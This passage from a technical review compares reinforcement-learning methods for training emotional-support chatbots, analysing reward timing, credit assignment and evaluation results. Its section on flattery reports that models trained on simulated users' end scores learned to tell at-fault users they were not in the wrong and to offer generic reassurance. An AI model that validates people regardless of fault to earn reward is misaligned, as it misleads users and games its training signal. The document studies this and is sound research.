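A language-model judge also rated five skills from 1 to 5, and every trained model beat the original on all of them. The PPO model with thinking scored highest on empathic depth (3.56) and core insight (3.44), compared with 3.10 and 3.02 for the GRPO model with thinking. The PPO model without thinking scored highest on practical suggestions (3.77). Core insight means connecting what a person has said into an account of what they need. It is the closest of these measures to exploration, since the top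 marks go to replies that point out a pattern in the person's behaviour and tentatively ask whether it fits.

Wang and colleagues also observed that models without the thinking step tended to give safe, generic replies, such as "I'm here for you" or "You're not alone," but they don't report how many. It is a little surprising that a model with this habit got the best marks for practical suggestions, though the rubric also gives high marks for an invitation to make a cup of tea, or for offering company when advice isn't wanted. The missing reasoning may not be the only cause of the generic replies, because the prompt without thinking also differs in calling for brief, casual replies.

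The thinking models also offer reassurance. In one published conversation, a user says that their boss cut them off in a meeting and said their idea lacked depth. The PPO model with thinking tells the user that they deserve to be heard, and later that speaking up took courage and was a kind of leadership. In its first four replies, it never asks what the idea was or whether the boss might have had a point. This user secretly wanted praise and support, so skipping those questions was the right choice for earning reward.

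### Did harder users train better models?

One might expect a simulated user who is harder to please to force the model to understand people better. Wang and colleagues built a more reserved user who reveals less and improves only when a reply addresses the hidden intention. This user responded positively to 33.1 percent of a fixed set of supportive replies, compared with 52.4 percent for the standard user. They then trained PPO models with each:

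| Model and test | Trained with standard user | Trained with harder user |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, standard test | 79.2 | 66.4 |
| Thinking, harder test | 59.6 | 44.7 |
| No thinking, standard test | 61.7 | 19.8 |
| No thinking, harder test | 47.7 | 25.9 |

The models trained with the standard user did better even on the harder test. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict user gives a weak model too little feedback to find out what works. A reward that comes only at the end would make this worse. If nearly every conversation ends in failure, a good third reply usually gets the same score as a bad one, so the model learns little from either. Practical suggestions got worse under the strict user, probably because few conversations lasted until advice was welcome.

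The standard user is lenient, and Wang and colleagues say it may respond well to general encouragement even when the encouragement doesn't address what it wants. A model can therefore earn points by being nice to a user who wanted a critical analysis. This may be why the models became so uniformly empathic even though half of the users secretly wanted something else.

### Does a long horizon prevent flattery?

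Zhang, Xie and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding the end of a conversation is not enough to stop a model from telling people what they want to hear. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the final emotion score and varied only the share of users who want validation, from none to half. In RLVER the share is 24.6 percent, which matches the combined share of users who want to hear they are not at fault and users who want praise.

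The models then responded to 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, half of them written by people the forum had judged to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34 percent of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised that figure by 3 to 4 points. Asking the model to be honest only reduced the rise from 13 points to 11. After training, the model could still tell the two groups of posters apart about as well as before, but it was more likely to side with posters in both.

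When no training users wanted validation, the figure stayed at 34 to 36 percent. Training on the end score therefore doesn't produce this behaviour by itself. The model learns it from what the users want, and it treats all users alike because it has no access to their individual preferences. During training, its endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71 to 92 percent. A different end score, a rating of the whole dialogue by a judge without access to the user's profile, had a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues also tested the RLVER team's released models. The GRPO model without thinking and both PPO models sided more often than the original model with at-fault posters who asked for honesty.

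None of this compares immediate rewards with rewards given only at the end, so immediate rewards might be worse, or no different. But waiting until the last turn doesn't help if the final score rewards pleasing the user, because a user who wants to hear that they did nothing wrong is still pleased at the end if the model has said so.

### What can a shared end score teach?

A shared end score works well for teaching habits that run through a whole conversation, such as tone, length and a general preference for empathy over advice. If all ten replies are warm and free of lecturing, crediting all ten for a good ending is about right. RLVER's models changed most clearly in these habits.

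The final score is less useful for learning what to do at a particular moment, because averaging out the undeserved credit takes many conversations. Suppose a platitude lowers the final score by 5 points on average, while final scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 25. If a trainer compares one conversation that contains the platitude with one that doesn't, the one with the platitude will score higher about 44 percent of the time. The trainer needs around 200 conversations of each kind before the average gap is twice its standard error.

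PPO can collect enough examples of a common reply quickly. RLVER's batch size was 32, so if half of the conversations contain the platitude, about 13 training steps are enough. But if the model challenges a user's belief in only one conversation out of 200, and this changes the final score by the same 5 points, PPO needs about 100 examples, which would take more than 600 steps to collect. The RLVER paper describes its PPO model's progress up to about step 350. The policy also changes during training, so a challenge at step 10 leads into a different conversation from one at step 300.

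Rewarding only the end of the conversation favours common forms of comfort over rarer attempts to challenge the user, even though the end score fully counts benefits that appear late. Zhang, Xie and colleagues saw something similar in their own runs. The model seldom tried challenging a user within a group of four conversations, so there were few chances to reward it for doing so.

### What does PPO's value estimate add?

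PPO's value function can reduce the problem, because it predicts the final score from the conversation so far. Take a conversation that ends at 90, in a scenario where the group average is 55. Before the sixth reply the forecast is 80. The sixth reply is a platitude, the forecast drops to 70, and the conversation then recovers. Without discounting, the platitude's credit depends on the method:

| Method | Calculation | Credit for the platitude |
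|---|---|---|
| GRPO, before dividing by the standard deviation | 90 − 55 | +35 |
| PPO with λ = 1 | 90 − 80 | +10 |
| PPO with λ = 0 | 70 − 80 | −10 |

With $\lambda = 1$, PPO accounts for how well the conversation was already going, but still gives the platitude some credit for the later recovery. With $\lambda = 0$, it penalises the platitude immediately. This works only if the forecast is accurate, which is difficult because the user's intention is hidden. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues used a user's opening message to predict what the user wanted, the balanced accuracy was only 63 percent.

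Wang and colleagues don't give a value for $\lambda$ in their settings, so it is unclear how much of this correction their PPO runs made. PPO beat GRPO by 7.2 points with thinking and lost by 6.6 without it, but GRPO also had four conversations per scenario to learn from, while PPO had one. Their conclusion that GRPO is steadier and PPO can reach higher scores fairly describes the four training runs, but it is weak evidence about credit assignment.

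## How does a reward look ahead to later turns?

*Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes MultiESC, an early support system that looks ahead to later turns. Before each reply, it picks one of ESConv's eight strategies, based partly on what human supporters tended to do at that point and partly on a forecast of the help-seeker's rating two turns later. The forecast comes from a model trained on ESConv's ratings. Four graduate students played help-seekers and compared MultiESC with a version that didn't look ahead. They preferred the full system for exploring the problem (47 percent of comparisons to 29) and for suggestions (45 to 31), but not for empathy (36 to 39). The full system also tended to ask about the situation early on instead of comforting the user first. These results are evidence that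 looking ahead can favour exploration, but the forecast only chose strategies and never served as a training reward. The version without the forecast imitated human supporters, so the study didn't compare looking ahead with pursuing immediate relief.

Later planners used simulated dialogues or learned value functions. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, search a tree of possible strategies and score each one by a judge's average rating of up to three later replies, excluding the current reply. Such searches are slow, so Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues (2025), in *DialogXpert*, train a small network to predict the return of each strategy, with a discount factor of 0.999. A language model suggests four strategies, and the network picks one without simulating dialogue. They report about 4 language-model calls per reply, compared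 with about 30 for an earlier tree-search planner. Their judge counted 98.8 percent of ESConv conversations as successes, after an average of 2.3 turns, which leaves very little to look ahead to, though the judge sometimes ended conversations too early.

### How RLFF-ESC works

RLFF-ESC (Reinforcement Learning from Future-oriented Feedback for Emotional Support Conversations) drops the list of strategies and trains the model that writes the replies. Yang, Chen and Wang (2025) introduced it in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*. It works like this:

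1. The program takes a conversation from a dataset such as ESConv and cuts it off where the supporter should speak next.
2. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B model writes four candidate replies.
3. A simulated user responds to each candidate, and the same 7B model carries on as the supporter. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, plays the user. Its instructions name the problem and the emotion, and tell it to answer in one short sentence.
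4. After each further exchange, a judge (the 72B model again) says whether the user's issue has been solved. It picks one of seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", which correspond to scores from −1 to 1.
5. The simulation stops when the score passes a threshold or the conversation reaches its turn limit.
6. The program combines the last score with the number of turns to get one number for the candidate.
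7. Candidates above a cutoff get the label "yes" and the rest get "no". A small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, learns to predict this label from the dialogue and the reply.
8. GRPO training begins. The policy writes four new replies to each dialogue, and the small model scores them. A reply also earns a bonus of 0.5 if the policy puts its reasoning and its answer between the required tags.

This design avoids the main obstacle to comparing single replies because all four candidates answer the same message, which makes the comparison fair at any turn, not only the first. This is possible because the dialogues come from a dataset. However, the policy therefore practises on conversations that other supporters led, rather than in situations its own replies would create.

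All the simulation happens before the reinforcement learning starts, so the reward model's predictions describe conversations in which an untrained model gives all the later replies. If training teaches the policy to make better use of the answers to its questions, asking questions becomes more valuable, but the reward for asking them stays the same. Yang and colleagues also trained a LLaMA-3.1-8B policy, for which the mismatch exists from the start because Qwen2.5 played the supporter in the simulations.

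### What it costs

One candidate needs one call to write the reply and another for the user's response. Each further turn needs three more, for the supporter, the user and the judge. With eight further turns that makes

$$4 \times (2 + 8 \times 3) = 104$$

model calls for a single point in a single conversation, 68 of them to the 72B model. ESConv has 1,040 training conversations with roughly 15 supporter messages each, so covering every message could take up to 1.6 million calls. Simulations that stop early bring the number down. Asking the judge several times per turn would push it up, and with ten verdicts per turn, as in Yang and colleagues' evaluation, the 104 calls become 392.

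The trainer runs the extra simulation only once. During GRPO, each reply needs a single call to a model with about a billion parameters. In MICA, Zhang and colleagues avoid this simulation by computing returns from the training conversations themselves.

### The speed bonus

Write $s$ for the judge's last score and $n$ for the number of supporter replies in the simulation, counting the candidate itself. The candidate's number is

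$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left(s + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The second term is a bonus for finishing quickly, and it can outweigh a better result:

| How the simulation ends | $s$ | $n$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success at turn 4 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Partial success at turn 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Full success at turn 8 | 1.0 | 8 | 0.56 |
| Partial success at turn 4 | 0.7 | 4 | 0.48 |
| No change by the turn limit | 0 | 9 | 0.06 |

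A conversation that leaves the user only partly better after two replies earns a higher reward than one that solves the problem after eight, if a score of 0.7 is enough to stop the simulation. It is enough in Yang and colleagues' evaluation, where the threshold is 0.5, but they don't give the threshold for training. A score of 0.7 also has to be an average of several verdicts, such as four of "significantly better" (1.0) and six of "moderately better" (0.5). If the judge gave only one verdict per turn in training and the threshold was 0.5, every success would score exactly 1.0, and only the speed bonus would distinguish one success from another.

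The bonus falls most steeply at the beginning. Finishing in three replies instead of two lowers the reward as much as losing 0.17 points of the judge's score, while finishing in eight instead of seven is equivalent to losing only 0.02. So an opening question that delays success from the second reply to the third has to improve the result noticeably to make up for the smaller bonus.

How much of this reaches the policy depends on the yes-or-no labels, and Yang and colleagues don't report that cutoff either. If it were 0.5, a candidate would get a "yes" only when

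$$s > 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

That means a score above 0.5 at turn 2, above 0.75 at turn 4 and above 0.875 at turn 8. The quick partial success and the slow full success would both count as "yes", so the difference between them would disappear. But a score of 0.7 would count as "yes" at turn 2 and "no" at turn 4.

Preferring the shorter of two equally helpful conversations makes sense, especially if a model might otherwise drag things out. The stopping rule is harder to defend, because Yang and colleagues want replies with enduring benefits, but the simulation ends as soon as the judge is satisfied and so can't show whether the relief lasts. If a reply soothes the user quickly, the simulation may run only one exchange ahead.

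In the wedding example, this reward could favour either opening. Suppose the judge rates the soothing conversation "moderately better" at every turn. That scores 0.5, which doesn't exceed a threshold of 0.5, so the simulation runs to the limit and the sympathetic reply gets a reward of 0.31. If the exploring conversation reaches "significantly better" at turn 4, the exploring question gets a higher reward, 0.63. But if a more lenient judge gives the soothing conversation 0.8 at turn 2, the sympathetic reply gets the higher reward, 0.65, even though the user would have ended up better off with the question.

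### Did it work?

In the tests, GPT-4o simulated the user and judged the conversation. Training used a different model, so the test results are less likely to reflect only a policy that had learned the quirks of its training judge. A conversation succeeded if the average of ten verdicts exceeded 0.5 within eight turns. ExTES, a second dataset, contains 11,177 support dialogues written by ChatGPT.

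| Success rate | ESConv, Qwen2.5 | ESConv, LLaMA-3.1 | ExTES, Qwen2.5 | ExTES, LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 16.9% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Imitating the dataset | 8.5% | 6.1% | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| ICL-AIF | 28.5% | 23.4% | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| RLFF-ESC | 41.5% | 35.5% | 32.5% | 30.2% |

ICL-AIF, the strongest alternative, also uses simulation. Two models act out a support conversation and a third gives them feedback, but the supporter isn't trained. RLFF-ESC clearly outperforms ICL-AIF on ESConv, but its lead on ExTES is about two points, which could be chance.

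Comparing RLFF-ESC with the untrained model under the standard prompt overstates the effect of training. When Yang and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen2.5 model the same prompt as RLFF-ESC, which asks for reasoning before the reply, its success rate on ESConv was 26.5 percent. Training therefore added 15 points, rather than the 25 measured against the standard prompt. ESConv's test set has 130 conversations, so a 15-point gap is about 2.6 times its standard error. The improvement is probably real, though a second training run might well give a different number.

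Success rates like these mean little outside the study that produced them. Many conversations ended with a score of exactly 0.5, and counting those as successes raises the rates considerably, although the ranking of the methods stays about the same. PPDPP, an earlier strategy planner, succeeded in 85 percent of ESConv conversations in Rakib and colleagues' comparison and in no more than 27 percent in Yang and colleagues'. The two teams used different supporter models and judging rules.

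The results give little sign that the speed bonus taught Qwen2.5 to rush, since training mainly made it succeed more often and only slightly faster. The average conversation fell from 7.58 turns before training to 7.18 after. If failed conversations count as eight turns, as these averages suggest, successful ones fell from about 6.4 turns to about 6.0.

Three annotators with a background in psychology compared replies to 100 ESConv dialogues. They preferred RLFF-ESC to ICL-AIF in 74 percent of cases overall, in 78 percent for empathy and in 76 percent for exploring the user's problem. They preferred it to the standard prompt in 92 percent of cases overall. So the trained model doesn't seem to have given up exploration for comfort, or the reverse. But the annotators rated single replies rather than holding conversations with the model, so their preferences can't show that its replies had better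 long-term effects. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether anyone's distress changed. The annotators also didn't see replies from the untrained model with the RLFF-ESC prompt, so that prompt may partly explain their preference.

### Was it the looking ahead that helped?

Yang and colleagues tried several other ways of training Qwen2.5 on ESConv:

| Training | Success rate |
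|---|---|
| None, same prompt | 26.5% |
| DPO on the simulated results | 31.5% |
| GRPO with a ranking reward model | 26.9% |
| GRPO with an untrained reward model | 18.5% |
| GRPO with the yes-or-no reward model | 41.5% |

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse outputs. Here, each pair contained the candidates with the best and worst simulated futures. The ranking reward model learned to order the candidates instead of labelling each one yes or no.

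In the control run with an untrained reward model, the success rate fell 8 points below the starting level, so GRPO and the formatting bonus can't explain the improvement by themselves. The reward has to carry information about which replies are good. Learning from simulated futures wasn't enough either, because the ranking model used the same simulations and produced almost no gain. DPO's 5-point difference could be due to chance.

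None of these runs replaces the look-ahead reward with an immediate one. A judge that scored each candidate right after the user's first response might have produced the same 15-point gain, since it could also distinguish a thoughtful reply from a clumsy one. Testing this would have taken only 12 model calls per context, instead of up to 104. Without that test, the results show that training on this reward helped, but not that looking ahead was the reason.

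### Does looking further ahead help?

One experiment, in *EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), varies how far ahead the policy predicts. After each reply, the policy takes the user's point of view and predicts how the user's needs, emotions and view of the situation will change. It can then repeat the prediction from the new state to look one step further ahead. Going from one step to three raised the success rate and empathy ratings. Beyond three steps the gains shrank, which the researchers attribute to errors building up from one prediction to the next.

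They also derive a limit on what a short look-ahead can miss. If no single reward is larger than $R_{\max}$, then cutting the return off after $n$ steps changes it by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,R_{\max}$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, the bound on the error is 19 times the largest possible reward per turn when looking ahead one step, and about 17 times when looking ahead three. The whole return can't exceed 20 times that reward, so the formula guarantees very little at these distances. The case for looking ahead three steps therefore depends on the experiment.

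That experiment provides only limited evidence about delayed relief. It used EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of everyday emotional situations, and the finished model's successful conversations averaged only 1.87 turns, so three steps of prediction usually reach past the end of the conversation. The judge also scored whether the predicted change was plausible and fitted the context, not whether the user would feel better. A separate reward for the whole conversation covered the user's predicted emotions. Longer predictions may have helped because they made the policy reason more about the user, not because they gave credit for later relief.

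Zhang and colleagues also ran RLFF-ESC and RLVER on the same base model, which comes close to a direct comparison between a look-ahead reward and an end-of-dialogue reward. On EmpatheticDialogues, the success rate was 90.8 percent for RLFF-ESC and 91.1 percent for RLVER. RLVER also led by 0.6 points on each of the three other datasets. Looking ahead gave no visible advantage, but there was little room for one because the untrained model already succeeded 88.7 percent of the time. The two methods also differ in much more than the timing of the reward.

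### Learning from hindsight

RLFF-ESC tries out replies before the outcome of the conversation is known. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, instead start from finished conversations and fix the weak replies. They reason that a language model may be unable to predict what will help someone, but can often identify a mistake once the person's reaction is available.

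Hong and colleagues began with the human conversations in the original ESConv. GPT-3.5 read each one to the end, identified three places where the supporter could have said something better, and wrote a replacement for each. The program picked one replacement at random and cut the conversation off there. A second copy of GPT-3.5 then wrote the rest of both sides. The researchers had fine-tuned this copy on 100 real conversations, because models without this training made the help-seekers too agreeable. For some continuations, they used a version trained on the quarter of conversations that had gone worst, to simulate people who were harder to help.

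GPT-3.5 predicted the help-seeker's final distress in each new conversation, using ten real conversations with the help-seekers' own ratings as examples. The reward was the drop from the initial distress to the predicted final distress, and it came only at the end of the conversation. Adding the new conversations made the dataset five times as large.

In one published example, the original supporter tells a student under pressure from their parents to make sure they see a counsellor. GPT-3.5's feedback is that this adds more pressure. In its replacement, the supporter tells the student they can take things at their own pace, then asks how they feel about it all now. The other two replacements in the example also end with questions.

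The last step is offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns only from a fixed set of conversations. A value function passes credit for a good ending back to the replies that made it likely. The original conversation and its revision are identical up to the replaced reply, so the value function learns from two continuations of the same dialogue. The final policy is a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that favours words with high predicted value.

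This method also rewards speed, though less obviously. Hong and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 and treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action, so a reward that arrives 100 supporter tokens later, after perhaps four short replies, counts for only 37 percent of its value. Other things being equal, this training favors helping in fewer words.

### A test with people

Hong and colleagues had 15 people talk to each of five anonymous systems three times, for up to 15 turns per conversation. Each person chose a problem from the dataset, such as depression or a job crisis, and kept to it throughout. The participants rated the systems from 1 to 5, and the reward was the drop in negative emotion over each conversation.

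| System | Comforting | Helpful | Drop in negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a reasoning prompt | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Imitating the best human conversations | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Offline RL on invented conversations | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Imitating the best revised conversations | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Offline RL on revised conversations | 3.5 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

The full method ranked first in helpfulness and in reducing negative emotion, and tied for first in comforting. It beat offline RL on invented conversations fairly convincingly, which suggests that revising real conversations produces better training data than inventing them. It beat imitation of the revised conversations by 0.3 points, but ratings within each system varied by 0.7 to 0.9. With only 15 participants, this is weak evidence that the reinforcement learning helped. The participants also picked their problems from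 a list, so some may have been acting.

Hong and colleagues observed that two of the weaker systems, the one that imitated human supporters and the one trained on invented conversations, did little except empathise. The full hindsight method suggested things to do, such as breathing exercises or talking to friends. RLVER also trained on the final result alone, but its models shifted from offering solutions to empathising. Rewarding the final result therefore doesn't seem to determine whether a model learns to comfort or to advise. The difference may come from the source of the final score, since RLVER's simulated users responded well to general encouragement, while the hindsight method learned from real help-seekers' ratings and GPT-3.5's predictions of them. The two projects also started from different models with different tendencies, and neither tried an immediate reward.

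## Can credit for immediate and later effects be combined?

Two methods published in 2026, MICA and CTC-GRPO, credit each reply partly for its immediate effect and partly for how the whole conversation goes. Both did much better than training on the end result alone. Much of the gain seems to come from scoring replies one at a time. There is less evidence that counting later effects improves on counting immediate ones.

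### A user with three needs

In March, *MAPO* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method now called MICA (Multi-granularity Intertemporal Credit Assignment). Its models practise in a simulated environment from *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). Both papers come from the company Nature Select and share three authors.

Instead of a single mood score, EMPA tracks three needs. The cognitive need is for someone to understand the problem and, where necessary, help the user see it differently. The affective need is to feel seen and accepted. The proactive need is to feel able to act. Each need has a number, and a user with all three at zero is satisfied. The distance from that point is

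$$d_t = \sqrt{c_t^2 + a_t^2 + p_t^2}$$

After each reply, a judge scores its effect on each need from −2 to +2, and the program updates the three numbers. MICA's reward is the decrease in distance, $r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$.

Suppose the needs are 12, 24 and 8, which gives a distance of 28. A sympathetic reply that also shows some understanding scores +1, +2 and 0. The needs fall to 11, 22 and 8, which reduces the distance to 25.9, so the reply earns 2.1. A sharp analysis that leaves the user feeling judged scores +2, −1 and 0. Its scores add up to +1, but the distance rises to 28.1 and the reply earns −0.1, because the −1 applies to the user's largest need, which is to feel accepted.

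The same arithmetic limits the reward for comfort, because once the affective need reaches zero, more comfort can't bring the user any closer to the satisfied point. If the reward used a single mood score instead, comfort alone could in principle raise it to the maximum.

The 30 test users start at an average distance of 32, and half have instructions to reject generic comfort. The best possible reply scores +2 on all three needs and covers a distance of at most 3.5, so a typical test user needs at least ten replies. *EMPA* tested existing models and found that many of the middle-ranked ones kept validating the user but made little progress on the other two needs. It suggests that training on people's short-term preferences may cause this, but doesn't test that explanation.

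The researchers tested whether empty sympathy could earn a high score. In 98 conversations, they replaced a reply with platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The reply's measured progress toward the satisfied point dropped by 4.4 on average. A cruder score, which measured the strength of a reply's effect but not its direction, failed the test by rising 1.7. The test was fairly easy because the researchers wrote the replacements to be bad.

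### How MICA calculates credit

For each scenario, the policy plays through four conversations. MICA then calculates two numbers for every reply:

1. The later-effects part starts from the reply's return, with a discount factor of 0.95. MICA compares it with the returns at the same turn in the four conversations. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation.
2. The immediate part starts from the reply's own reward. MICA compares it with the rewards of all replies, at every turn, in the four conversations.

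The reply's advantage is a weighted sum of the two:

$$A_t = \alpha\,\frac{G_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are computed from the returns at turn $t$, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are computed from all the immediate rewards. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. They name each part after the set of values it is compared with, confusingly calling the later-effects part the "turn-level advantage" and the immediate part the "group-level advantage".

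The sets differ because a return adds up the remaining rewards in a conversation, so its typical size depends on the turn. In a plot from one point in training, returns rose with the turn number. This would be expected if the average reply was still making the user feel worse, because earlier returns would include more negative rewards. Comparing returns across turns would have given replies credit just for coming late. Immediate rewards showed no such trend, so MICA can pool them across turns. A group of four 15-turn conversations provides 60 immediate rewards to compare, but only four returns for each turn.

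Replies at the same turn still answer different messages, so the comparison remains noisy. Zhang and colleagues call it a practical proxy for comparing replies in matching situations.

The wedding example shows what the mixture does. Take the two conversations as the whole group, and use the changes in mood as the rewards. The eight changes have a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 7.7. The sympathetic opening changed the mood by +15, so its immediate part is (15 − 7.5) / 7.7 = +0.97. Its return is the lower of the two, and with only two conversations that makes its later-effects part −1. Half of each adds up to −0.01. The same calculation for every reply gives:

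| Turn | A: change | A: mixed credit | B: change | B: mixed credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15 | −0.01 | −2 | −0.11 |
| 2 | +5 | −0.66 | +7 | +0.47 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.99 | +20 | +1.31 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.99 | +15 | +0.99 |

GRPO would give every reply in B an advantage of +1. MICA gives the most credit to the challenge at turn 3, but it gives the question that opened B slightly less credit than the sympathy that opened A, even though the question's return is 16 points higher. The question would get more credit than the sympathy if the later-effects part had a weight above about 0.52.

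The immediate change has so much influence because MICA counts it twice. A return already includes the reply's own reward, and the immediate part then adds it again. In this example, a point gained immediately counts about 2.1 times as much as a point gained one turn later.

Zhang and colleagues justify the equal weights by proving that they give the mixture the lowest variance. Both parts have a variance of 1, so if $c$ is the correlation between them,

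$$\text{Var}(A) = 1 - 2\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-c)$$

The variance is smallest when $\alpha$ is one half. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that equal weights give the most accurate credit. If every reply got the same credit, the variance would be zero and the model would learn nothing. The better argument for equal weights is that they were among the best when Zhang and colleagues tried a range of values.

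Commercial agents use similar schemes. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) trained a sales agent on scores for each turn and a score for the whole session, normalising the two separately before adding them. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a customer-service agent for food delivery by adding the customer's final satisfaction to scores for each turn, subtracting a penalty for handing out vouchers, and normalising the total. Both studies' turn scores cover things like style and following the rules, so neither compares immediate relief with later relief.

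### How much did the mixture help?

Zhang and colleagues compared MICA with other training methods that used the same simulator, prompts and number of conversations. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, was the judge during training. In the tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user and judged the replies, and conversations could last up to 45 turns.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: EMPA score | Qwen2.5-7B: cases passed (of 30) | Qwen3-32B: EMPA score |
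|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0 | 68.9 |
| Conversation total (GRPO) | 28.2 | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| Immediate changes only | 50.3 | 5.7 | 78.3 |
| Mixed (MICA) | 58.2 | 8.7 | 84.2 |

The GRPO run effectively uses an end-of-dialogue reward, because the changes in distance add up to the total fall in distance. For the smaller model, replacing that total with each reply's own change added 22 points, and MICA added another 8. For the larger model, the same two steps added 5 and 6 points.

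The immediate-only run used REINFORCE++, which also works without a value network. When Zhang and colleagues used REINFORCE++ on the conversation total, the smaller model scored 31.7, so the choice of algorithm explains little of the 22-point gap. With four conversations per scenario, this model learned more from a clear signal about each reply's own effect than from a noisy signal about the whole conversation.

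This result doesn't mean that rewarding immediate comfort works well, because EMPA's judge can give a reply immediate credit for helping the user understand the problem or feel able to act. A good question might therefore earn credit immediately, even if it did nothing for the user's mood. Ignoring later effects could do more harm with a reward that measured only mood.

The EMPA score may also favour methods that credit each reply. Of its nine components, the one that measures how much closer the user ended to the satisfied point has only 13 percent of the weight. Steadiness has 40 percent, and covers how many replies helped, how well they matched the user's needs and how few did harm. A model trained on the change after every reply is trained directly for steadiness. The number of cases passed ranks the methods in the same order, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because to pass,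 a model must make enough total progress over its replies and either bring the user close to the satisfied point or keep its support well aimed throughout.

Qwen3-32B's starting score is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report 68.9 for the untrained model, but it scores 14.8 on the *EMPA* leaderboard. The two papers' scores for untrained Qwen3-8B are close, at 13.3 and 12.2, so a difference in how they ran the larger model seems more likely than a general difference in scoring. The comparison between the training methods still holds because all the methods started from the same model.

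On two other tests of emotional intelligence, the differences were much smaller. MICA raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on EmoBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, from 51.5 to 54.2 percent, and its EQ-Bench score from 54.5 to 55.8.

### Do later effects add anything?

To find out what each part contributes, Zhang and colleagues trained models with only one of them:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: score | Qwen2.5-7B: passed | Qwen3-8B: score | Qwen3-8B: passed |
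|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate part only | 50.8 | 6.0 | 38.5 | 5.7 |
| Later-effects part only | 54.5 | 6.7 | 36.1 | 5.7 |
| Both | 58.2 | 8.7 | 41.5 | 8.3 |

Combining credit for immediate and later effects worked best on both models. Credit for later effects alone did better than credit for immediate effects alone on one model and worse on the other. The training curves show the same ranking and suggest one reason the combination helps. With immediate credit alone, the size of the updates to Qwen2.5-7B spiked to more than four times the highest level reached with the combination.

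Even a consistent winner would have been hard to interpret, because the two parts differ in more than their horizon. The later-effects part normalises each value against a set of only four from the same turn, including the value itself, while the immediate part uses every turn in the group. If the later-effects part does badly, the cause could be the long horizon or the small comparison set. A cleaner experiment would also normalise immediate rewards turn by turn, so only the horizon differed.

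The differences are also small compared with the variation between experiments. The table's figures are averages over three random seeds with small error bars, but when Zhang and colleagues varied the weights in a separate experiment, the immediate part alone passed 8.0 of 30 cases instead of 6.0. The mixture passed 9.0 in that experiment, a lead of one case. Mixing plausibly helps, since it has an advantage on both models, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

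### Levels, changes and different judges

Zhang and colleagues tested their objection to level rewards on Qwen3-8B, which scored 13.3 before training. When they used only the immediate part, rewarding the level raised the score to 18.2, while rewarding the change raised it to 38.5. In the "turn-level" setting, the scores were much closer, at 31.5 for the level and 34.0 for the change.

The comparison sets explain the pattern well. Levels tend to be better in later turns, so pooling them across all turns gives replies credit for coming late. Comparing levels only with others from the same turn removes that advantage. Changes don't have this trend, so MICA can safely pool them.

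The choice of judge made little difference to the final scores. Zhang and colleagues trained four models with each of three judges (Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.7), and any one model's scores differed by at most 2.7 points. This makes sense, because the judges largely agreed on which needs a reply had helped, and MICA's normalisation removes most of the difference in the size of their rewards. MICA is therefore unlikely to work only by exploiting one judge's quirks, but the judges could still share mistakes, since they are all language models following the same scoring instructions.

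A sample conversation suggests that the judge's scores can be coarse. Over twelve turns, the trained model congratulates a user who is delighted to have learned to parallel park. Eleven of the twelve replies score +1 on all three needs. The other reply, which calls the user's driving licence a medal they earned along the way, scores +1, +3 and +3, although the stated maximum is 2. If the judge gives nearly every reply the same score, crediting replies separately can't do much to distinguish them.

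Scoring every reply also takes time. For the smaller models, the judge took about 30 minutes on eight A100 processors to score the conversations in one training step.

### EIBench and centred credit

*EIBench*, released in June 2026 by researchers at Nanjing University and Alibaba, avoids the separate judge because its simulated user updates its own state after every reply. It has 2,009 training scenarios and 213 test scenarios, of four types:

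| Scene | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Comfort someone after a bad event | The user lost their job after eight years and can't face telling the family |
| Repair | Rebuild trust after its own mistake | The model plays a partner who forgot an anniversary |
| Charm | Build a connection from nothing | The model plays a new student meeting a reserved roommate |
| Defense | Keep a limit under pressure | A customer demands a refund after the deadline |

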